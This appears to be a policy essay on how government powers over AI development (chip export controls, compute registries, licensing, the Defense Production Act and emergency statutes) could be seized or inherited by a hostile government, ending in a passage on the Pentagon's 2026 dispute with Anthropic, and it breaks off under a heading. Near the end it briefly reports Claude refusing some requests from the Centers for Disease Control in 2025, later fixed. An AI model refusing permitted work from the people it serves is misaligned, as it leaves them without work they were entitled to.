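# Keeping AI control powers from being seized or inherited by a hostile government

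## The worry and the powers it concerns

Governments have begun to acquire powers to see who is building advanced AI, to license it and to stop it. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, the European Union can demand changes to the largest general-purpose models, and several American states make developers report serious incidents. Officials defend these powers on grounds of safety or national security. But the government that creates them, or a later one it did not choose, can also use them to stop an opponent's model, or one that a critical newspaper or a company out of favour depends on.

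A control regime here means the laws, offices, records and technical devices through which a government can see, permit, restrict or stop AI activity. A hostile government, meaning one that would use the regime to weaken opponents or escape legal limits, can gain control of it in two ways. In executive seizure, a sitting head of government takes over the regime for ends, or by means, that its makers did not authorize. In political inheritance, the regime passes lawfully to a later government, whatever that government wants to do with it.

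An official who exceeds the statute and a successor who stays inside it call for different defences. A court, an inspector general or a deadline can catch the official, but they do little about a successor who appoints officers in the ordinary way and has different enemies. Protection against that successor has to come from the statute itself, which should grant only narrow powers and require companies to hand over little.

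### Compute, frontier models and chokepoints

Many of the powers apply to hardware because compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers, and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) usually takes a very large amount of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four properties that make it easier to govern. Compute is detectable because a big training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, while a file is much harder to keep from people. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Its supply is also concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating several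 steps.

That last property creates chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. Sastry and colleagues point to chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Controls can also be narrow because large-scale AI computing is concentrated. The same paper estimates that data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Renting enough cloud compute for a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices. A rule with that threshold would not affect students, university labs or start-ups.

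That level falls over time, though, because better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the compute that any given capability requires. A regulator who wants to keep control of a particular dangerous capability therefore has to regulate smaller computers, which more people own. Sastry and colleagues advised leaving small machines alone and using the time gained to build defences.

Evasion also pushes governments to expand controls. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes how American chip controls grew in about two years from a short list of products barred from China into the Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a worldwide rule on large chip clusters and advanced models. He attributes the growth largely to smuggling and half-legal workarounds, which each new rule was meant to stop. Controls can also shrink, since the next administration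 announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework.

### Four kinds of power

A compute registry is an official record of who holds AI chips, where they are, or who runs large training jobs on them. In the version Sastry and colleagues sketch, manufacturers put a physical identifier on each chip, manufacturers and resellers report every transfer, and auditors check the registry for missing chips. The registry does not stop anyone by itself, but whoever holds it can use it to identify whom to stop.

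Licensing power is the authority to require developers to get permission before they train a model, release it or offer it to a class of users. A regulator could also exercise this power through cloud companies, by requiring them to refuse large-scale compute to any developer who has not submitted an audit and to cut off access later if a violation appears to have occurred. Delay alone can harm a developer, since one that waits a few months may fall behind the frontier.

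Chokepoint controls act on supply. They include export bans and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that report on, verify or restrict how the owner uses the chip. A government with this power can deny an opponent the means to train a model, so it does not need to find fault with the opponent's model.

Emergency orders rest on emergency statutes, which are standing laws that give the executive extra powers once it declares an emergency or a defense need. The usual American example is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar power for AI. Because these orders are meant to take effect quickly, they leave the least time for review.

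### The argument and who has made it

The case against building such powers has four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. **The powers are durable.** They outlast the officials who made them. Whether this holds depends on how well legal limits, expiry dates and independent offices survive a change of government.
2. **A hostile government may come during the regime's life.** The record of democratic backsliding and breakdown in other countries bears on this, as does the question of how far that record carries over.
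3. **It could reuse the powers.** Here the tests are what the statutes permit, what officials have already done under them, what the registry records and what the chips physically allow.
4. **The added harm may exceed the safety gained.** What counts is marginal harm, the harm a hostile government could do with the regime beyond what it could do anyway with police, tax inspectors and older emergency laws.

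The American evidence for the first premise is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before his successor rescinded it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new administration also inherited export-control law and used it in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. A president can quickly rescind a predecessor's order, but statutes administered by an office with its own staff tend to remain in force.

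The fourth premise is a comparison that can be written as a rough inequality. Let S be the harm the regime can be expected to prevent, p the probability that a hostile government will hold it at some point, and H the additional harm that government would then do. The regime does more harm than good if p × H is greater than S. If p is one in ten, H must be more than ten times S. The formula is too simple in at least two ways. A hostile government might neglect the safety work, which would lower S, and a safeguard that lowers H by slowing officials down may also lower S.

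The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a regulatory choke point designed with good intentions will "inevitably" become a political tool for the administration that inherits it. The institute would rather have developers share models with the Commerce Department's testing center a few weeks before release, under existing arrangements. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a successor may discard the tool, as happened with the 2023 order. But the inheritance argument still holds if political use is likely enough.

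An earlier and more careful version of this worry came from people who think compute governance is promising, which gives it some weight. Sastry and colleagues asked how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse a chip registry, and held that governments should answer that question before building one. They also warned that remote shut-off mechanisms would attract hijacking attempts, and that centralized power has often been used to suppress dissent, though that history is not specific to chip registries. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues added in a companion summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that officials might find new opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour.

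Ball's objection to on-chip controls is more technical. He argues that a processor that inspected computations for signs of malicious use would be a government-mandated security hole in all frontier hardware, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance of all AI computing on those chips. His precedent is the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which exploited, at least in part, the access that federal law requires carriers to provide for wiretaps. In that case the hostile government was foreign and gained access without taking power in the United States. Ball also calls a central AI regulator a "legal chokepoint", but his concern there is that teachers, hospitals, lawyers and media companies would lobby it to slow down a competitor. That supports the claim that others can reuse the power, but it is little evidence about would-be autocrats.

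Critics make this argument most forcefully against proposals to control the world's whole supply of AI chips. Supporters of strict controls often compare the chips to uranium, as do Sastry and colleagues, with reservations. The critics reply that uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have far more uses, so an inspector would have to look at what people are doing with them to tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one. Whoever ran that inspection system during a period of democratic backsliding might use it to make their rule permanent.

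Much of this disagreement is about whether a regulator could check that a computation complied with the rules without learning anything else about it. Sastry and colleagues hoped for technical methods that would allow this, but the critics doubt that anyone will find one that works well enough. The critics still accept some export controls and identity checks on large cloud customers, because they think the danger rises with the severity of the control.

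### The case for central control

Governments usually prefer to fine or tax after harm has occurred. Sastry and colleagues make an exception for harm so large that no responsible party could compensate for it, and they count catastrophic and national security risks among the likely cases. A power to prevent such harm has to be used before an AI system is released, so somebody has to hold it.

Ball opposes a central regulator but accepts much of this. He writes that free societies have a legitimate interest in constraining catastrophic misuse of new capabilities, and he doubts that police could keep up if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day. He would give oversight to competing private bodies, but government would still authorize and supervise them, so his scheme reduces the central power without removing it.

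Voluntary cooperation also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service names three in the current federal review of frontier models: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. If one firm stays out and releases a dangerous model, the good conduct of the others does not help. Supporters of central control can also point to nuclear materials, where inspections, export controls and careful accounting have accompanied a low rate of proliferation for decades. Sastry and colleagues think the regime probably deserves some of the credit, though North Korea got around it.

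A government's executive branch can have power over AI even without an AI statute. In the summer of 2026, an export-control order kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first offered GPT-5.6 only to organizations that the government had vetted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the Anthropic order had created the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and that outsiders could hardly tell concern for safety from dislike of the company.

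If the executive can already do this much, a statute might reduce its power. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, fixed timelines and someone accountable for the outcome, from reserved discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. Export officials have long published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that trigger their rules while keeping their assessment methods classified, and she wants them to do the same for AI.

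But a statute that limits the government's power also grants it authority. According to an analysis at Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute, and courts would have stopped any attempt. Improvised power is weaker in that companies can refuse to comply and judges can void it. The laboratories went along anyway, and De Mooy suspects they did so because resisting would have hurt them more. A law with clear limits would protect them better against today's improvisation, but it would also give a hostile successor firmer legal authority within those limits.

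### The powers in place in December 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the nearest thing to a federal review of frontier models. President Trump signed it on June 2. The order sets up a classified process to benchmark how capable models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they choose those partners together with officials.

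Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under Section 5, the order creates no new right that a court could enforce against the government, so the order itself gives no remedy to a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model. A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is also voluntary. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

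Officials completed the framework for the model reviews in early August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions that were still unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration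 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also charges that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The secrecy matters particularly for inheritance, because a later administration could change what it asks of developers under the framework, and nobody outside would have a text to compare.

On September 29 the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models in training and in use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The president called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but no law enforces them. After a meeting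 on December 3 the White House announced target dates of December 31, 2026 for the internal team and the auditor to be in place, and January 31, 2027 for minimum standards and a first board committee review (CNA, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced on October 4, is to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days. Its four leaders, headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, report to the president and his chief of staff. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the regulators that Crowell & Moring says are investigating AI more aggressively. He therefore answers to the president on AI policy while leading an agency that can sue AI companies.

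The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

State AI laws in the US mostly require companies to provide information. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of laws requiring transparency plans and critical incident reports, along with safety audits in Illinois and a process for validating AI auditors in California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires registration. In December 2025, President Trump directed his advisers to seek a federal law that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Such a law would remove state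 regulators, whom the president does not appoint, from AI oversight.

| Power | What the government learns | What it can stop | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities of the models that developers submit | Nothing, on the order's own terms; officials help choose early users | Director of the NSA, after consultation | No outside reviewer under the order; Congress can hold hearings |
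| Chip export controls | Buyers, destinations and uses, from licence applications | Exports of listed chips and chipmaking tools; in June 2026, access to two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Congress; courts only narrowly, because export law exempts most decisions from ordinary administrative review |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documents, incident reports, the Commission's own evaluations | Sale or supply of a model in the EU, through demands with fines behind them | European Commission | Court of Justice of the EU |
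| State laws | Safety plans, incident reports, registrations, audits | Little directly; states can penalize violations | State agencies and attorneys general | State and federal courts |
| White House accord | Whatever the companies choose to share | Nothing | The companies | Auditors whom the companies hire; their boards |
| Super Intelligence Force | What it gathers from companies and the public | Nothing by itself | Four officials | The president and his chief of staff |

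The listed powers that can stop a model or its hardware outright, export control and the AI Act, are based on legislation and stay in force until a legislature changes them. A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409 or dissolve the task force on the first day in office, or could just as easily keep both and use them for other purposes.

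## Tracing the legal routes to a takeover

A president who wants to stop an AI model, or to take control of one, has to turn that wish into an order that a company must obey. In the United States the route usually runs through a statute that Congress passed for some other purpose. Anyone judging a power can trace the route with five questions:

1. What must someone find before the power applies?
2. Who makes that finding?
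3. What can the order require?
4. What does a company risk if it refuses?
5. How soon can a court act?

A finding is a formal statement that a condition in the statute exists, such as a shortage or a threat. It restrains a president little if he makes it himself and courts defer to it. In June 2026 President Trump wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The same memo authorized Hegseth to seek voluntary agreements with industry to relieve weapons shortages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. This was a mild use of the Defense Production Act, since no company had to sign anything. But the president settled the first two questions alone, in one document, and the Act's harsher powers are invoked in much the same way.

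### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress has since broadened the Act to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

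Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in it. The first lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, for software as well as weapons, and few people dispute it. The second, much broader power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but has otherwise used it so rarely that courts have had little occasion to define its limits.

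A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would worry about going to prison.

The president can delegate these powers. A 2012 executive order divides them among departments, and a president can change the division without Congress's approval. In September 2026, Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to a local news report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). If the commerce secretary resisted issuing an order to an AI company, a president could similarly look for a more willing department and reassign the power to it.

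Title III lets the president use loans, grants and purchase commitments, rather than orders, to expand the supply of something the president has found essential to national defense. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump made that finding for oil production, refining and related activities on October 22, 2026. He also waived statutory requirements of section 303, the provision he was using, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). When the administration announced $150 million under the Act for gasoline and diesel, experts told CBS News that it would do little to lower prices, partly because the country already produces more fuel than it uses. Their doubts had no legal effect because the president makes the finding.

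A president can also use federal funding to reward friends. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) names a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York as the latest recipient. Republican backing does not prove that politics decided the awards, since Republicans support many energy projects on their merits. But a president who wanted to favour a friendly AI developer could pay for its data centers and leave its rivals to finance their own. The rivals would find this hard to challenge, because the government would not have ordered them to do anything.

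Both parties have used the Act this way. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool for presidents who want to subsidize favoured industries. Some members of Congress objected when President Biden spent Title III money on clean energy. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a "truly socialist president" would do well to read the Act carefully. From the right's perspective, this is the risk of political inheritance, since people who enjoy a broad power today may dislike its next holder.

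Title VII lets the government require businesses to answer questions about the industrial base. It also contains the rules for voluntary agreements and for blocking certain corporate transactions. President Biden used the information power in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required companies to report on their training of the largest models, the results of safety tests, and how they protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power, which was the beginnings of a compute registry. By late January 2024, companies were about to start reporting their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

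President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Title VII did not change, so a later president could require the reports again with another order.

The episode also left a precedent, which Rozenshtein thinks "cuts both ways". AI companies can no longer easily argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, because the government has already applied it and the industry went along. But the government's authority to ask companies questions does not establish that it can give them orders. Although Republicans had called the reporting rules "overreach", in February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in a dispute over military use of its model Claude. Rozenshtein thinks he probably had Title I in mind. The precedent set by Biden's lawyers contributed slightly to this threat, though they had used the Act for a different purpose.

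### Two demands on an AI company

Rozenshtein considers two orders the government might give under Title I. In the first, officials demand an existing model without the contractual terms that forbid certain uses, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In the second, they demand that the company retrain the model to remove its learned restrictions. The government's legal authority depends largely on whether it is asking for a product the company already makes.

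Officials would argue that the first demand changes only the terms of sale, not the model's weights or abilities. The regulations for the queue-jumping power let a company refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override that refusal, and the allocation power expressly covers the conditions of supply. Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is certain to succeed. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

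Retraining looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act lets them demand goods a company does not ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. The regulations partly support him, because by default they let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines services to include the development of critical technology.

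A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear words from Congress before accepting that it granted a power of vast importance. If training a model is an editorial choice, forcing a company to retrain it could violate the First Amendment, though the Supreme Court has not decided that.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One federal magistrate judge refused the request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other laws, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act.

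On this reading, a hostile government has a fair chance of legally obtaining a model on its own terms, and a poorer chance of legally having it rebuilt. Obtaining the model may be enough, because many uses that would help an autocrat, such as sorting through intercepted messages, need a capable model and a contract that does not forbid them. The model can still refuse if its developer trained it to.

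A company that received such an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency halt that a judge can sometimes grant within days. But officials may not need to issue the order. Baker observes that a company can give way in private talks simply because the government has a power it could use. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act does not let officials appoint a chief executive. An unnamed source said they could instead force Nvidia to shift production to military work, which would cut its profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's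 *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, and it is unclear whether anyone conveyed the idea to Nvidia. If the report is right, officials were considering using a lawful power for a purpose the Act does not mention, and a court would have had no order to review.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers were set to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until January 30, 2026, and later extended them through September. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them to December 11, and the president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R.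 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Government funding runs out on the same day. On December 3, Congress had still not agreed on what would follow, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House budget office had asked for a stopgap until March 31 (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress included an extension in it, as it did in September. Democrats take over both chambers on January 3 and could then demand limits as a condition of renewal, though the president could veto them.

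An expiry would not remove everything. The rules on voluntary agreements and the power to block certain foreign acquisitions are permanent.

September's extension changed only the Act's expiration date. H.R. 7688, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would rewrite much of the Act and raise the $10,000 fine to $100,000. A similar text went to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. The defense bill passed the House in July and then stalled in the Senate, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and Congress had not finished it by early December.

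### Four other routes

Even if the Defense Production Act lapsed, a president would have other laws to use against an AI company. The table applies the five questions to each of these laws and includes Title I for comparison.

| Route | Finding | Who makes it | What the order can do | Penalty for refusal | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Necessary or appropriate for national defense | President or a delegated department | Put government orders first; allocate goods and services | Up to a year in prison | Ordinary suit; emergency halt possible within days |
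| Export control letter | Unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or user | Commerce Department | Require a licence for named exports | Up to 20 years in prison | Mainly constitutional claims, or claims that officials exceeded the statute |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | National emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | President | Block or prohibit dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Up to 20 years in prison | Ordinary suit, but courts rarely question the emergency |
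| Supply-chain risk designation | Risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Defense secretary or another agency head | Exclude a supplier from government systems | Loss of contracts | Limited; depends on the statute used |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war for wire networks; any national emergency for radio | President | Close or take over communications facilities | Usually up to a year in prison | Ordinary suit; no ruling on internet services |

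Export control law, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, is probably the quickest legal route. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, named after the wording of the rules, that requires it to get a licence for specified exports. The letter takes effect on receipt, without public notice or a comment period. In August 2022 the department used one to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule. It tightened that rule in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the department sent Nvidia another letter, this time covering the H20, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of stock.

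The letter is convenient for executive seizure because it can target a single company and outsiders may not see it. The statute behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date, so a later government also inherits the power. The power covers only exports, but the law counts showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so such a letter can disrupt a laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

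The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 only after declaring an emergency, which presidents do often. The law's main limit is that it covers only property or transactions in which a foreign country or national has some interest. That excludes little in an industry with foreign investors, customers and chip suppliers. In his 2023 AI order, President Biden relied partly on an existing emergency under this law when he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models. The law also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers what a model writes.

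A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from its own purchases. Under its version, the Pentagon must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier can still sell to private customers, but many large companies are also defense contractors and may drop it to be safe. If the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons, the statute bars the usual challenge to a contract decision. A separate law for such exclusions across the government gives the supplier 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. Rozenshtein points out that this power fits badly with the Defense Production Act. Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to use the Act to compel its help because the military needed it so much.

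As written, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the most drastic of these powers. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close facilities for wire communication or have the government run them. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and presidents last used the section in the Second World War. It is unclear whether it covers a data center that serves an AI model over the internet, but a government could act as if it does and leave the company to sue.

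### What courts have stopped, and how long it took

The leading case on presidential seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government conceded that it had not met the Act's conditions and called the procedure too slow for the crisis. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills by other means.

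Later courts adopted the method for judging presidential power in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when he acts with authority from Congress. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman's action fell into the last group partly because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947.

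Jackson's scheme poses a problem for anyone drafting a control regime, because any order that fits within the new statute falls into the strongest category of presidential power, whoever gives it and whatever their unstated reason. The scheme also suggests that Congress can reduce this risk by barring officials from licensing speech, ordering retraining or seizing a model. A president who tried any of these would then be acting against an express prohibition and could not argue that Congress left the matter open.

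In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court took a similarly strict approach to the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the emergency economic powers act. It held by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a sign that courts would resist a stretched reading of the Defense Production Act. The ruling is limited evidence for this, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the others used ordinary statutory interpretation. The Court also left intact the president's finding that an emergency existed and the powers to block and prohibit transactions, which are the powers a hostile government would want to use against an AI company. Trump announced new tariffs under a different trade law on the day of the ruling.

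The value of a court victory depends on what happened before it. The next table compares the steel and tariff cases with a few other disputes over national security orders.

| Order | First ruling against it | How it ended | In effect meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | 21 days | Supreme Court rejected it after 55 days | Yes, almost throughout |
| Ban on TikTok downloads, ordered August 6, 2020 | 52 days | Next president withdrew it in June 2021 | No |
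| Listing of Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, January 14, 2021 | 57 days | Pentagon dropped it in May 2021 | Investment ban had not begun |
| Emergency tariffs, first ordered February 1, 2025 | 116 days | Supreme Court rejected them after 384 days | Yes |
| Export letter to Nvidia, August 26, 2022 | None | Public rule replaced it that October | Yes |

The first rulings on steel, TikTok and Xiaomi all came within two months, but TikTok and Xiaomi escaped harm that the steel companies suffered, mainly because their orders did not take effect immediately. Both orders allowed weeks before the bans began, and judges ruled hours before TikTok's download ban and three days before Xiaomi's investment ban. Truman took the mills at once. A judge refused the companies an emergency halt the next day, and when another judge ruled for them three weeks later, an appeals court suspended his ruling within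 a day or so.

Suspensions like that matter as much as the speed of the first court. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them for almost nine more months while it appealed, and importers had paid well over $100 billion by the end. The importers could ask for refunds, but a developer that kept its model off the market for 55 days, as long as the steel companies waited for their victory, could not recover its lead over a competitor. A newspaper that lost its AI tools for the last 55 days of an election campaign would not get them back until after the vote.

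## Checking the law against practice: US orders to AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration tried several of these routes on American AI companies. The president and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic in February and March, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control letter in June, and over the summer officials influenced who could use new models first. The Pentagon dispute is by far the best documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records.

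### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

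On February 24, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes.

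These actions had different legal footings, and they have fared differently in court.

| Action | Authority cited | What it required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's threat, February 24 | Defense Production Act | Claude without the two restrictions | He did not carry it out |
| President's post, February 27 | None | All agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | A judge blocked it on March 26 and ruled against it on August 27 |
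| Hegseth's post, February 27 | None | Military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Same |
| Designation, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion from the Pentagon's national security systems | The same judge set it aside on August 27 |
| Designation, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Removal from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | An appeals court upheld it on September 25; still in force |

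Agencies obeyed the president's post within hours, although it cited no statute. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that his agency was dropping it. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. The court order of March 26 stopped most of the measures before that forecast could be tested.

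The government gave its written reasons on March 2, one business day after the posts, in a four-page memo signed by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government did not dispute this in court, but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

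The government has a better argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that a vital AI supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Claude had hindered a public agency once, in 2025, when it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael made a similar case on television on November 20, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saying that contractors who build weapons cannot rely on a product whose terms forbid weapons work. The terms he described were broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

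These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never contested. They do not explain why a housing agency had to drop Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not use Claude for accounting.

### Two statutes and two outcomes

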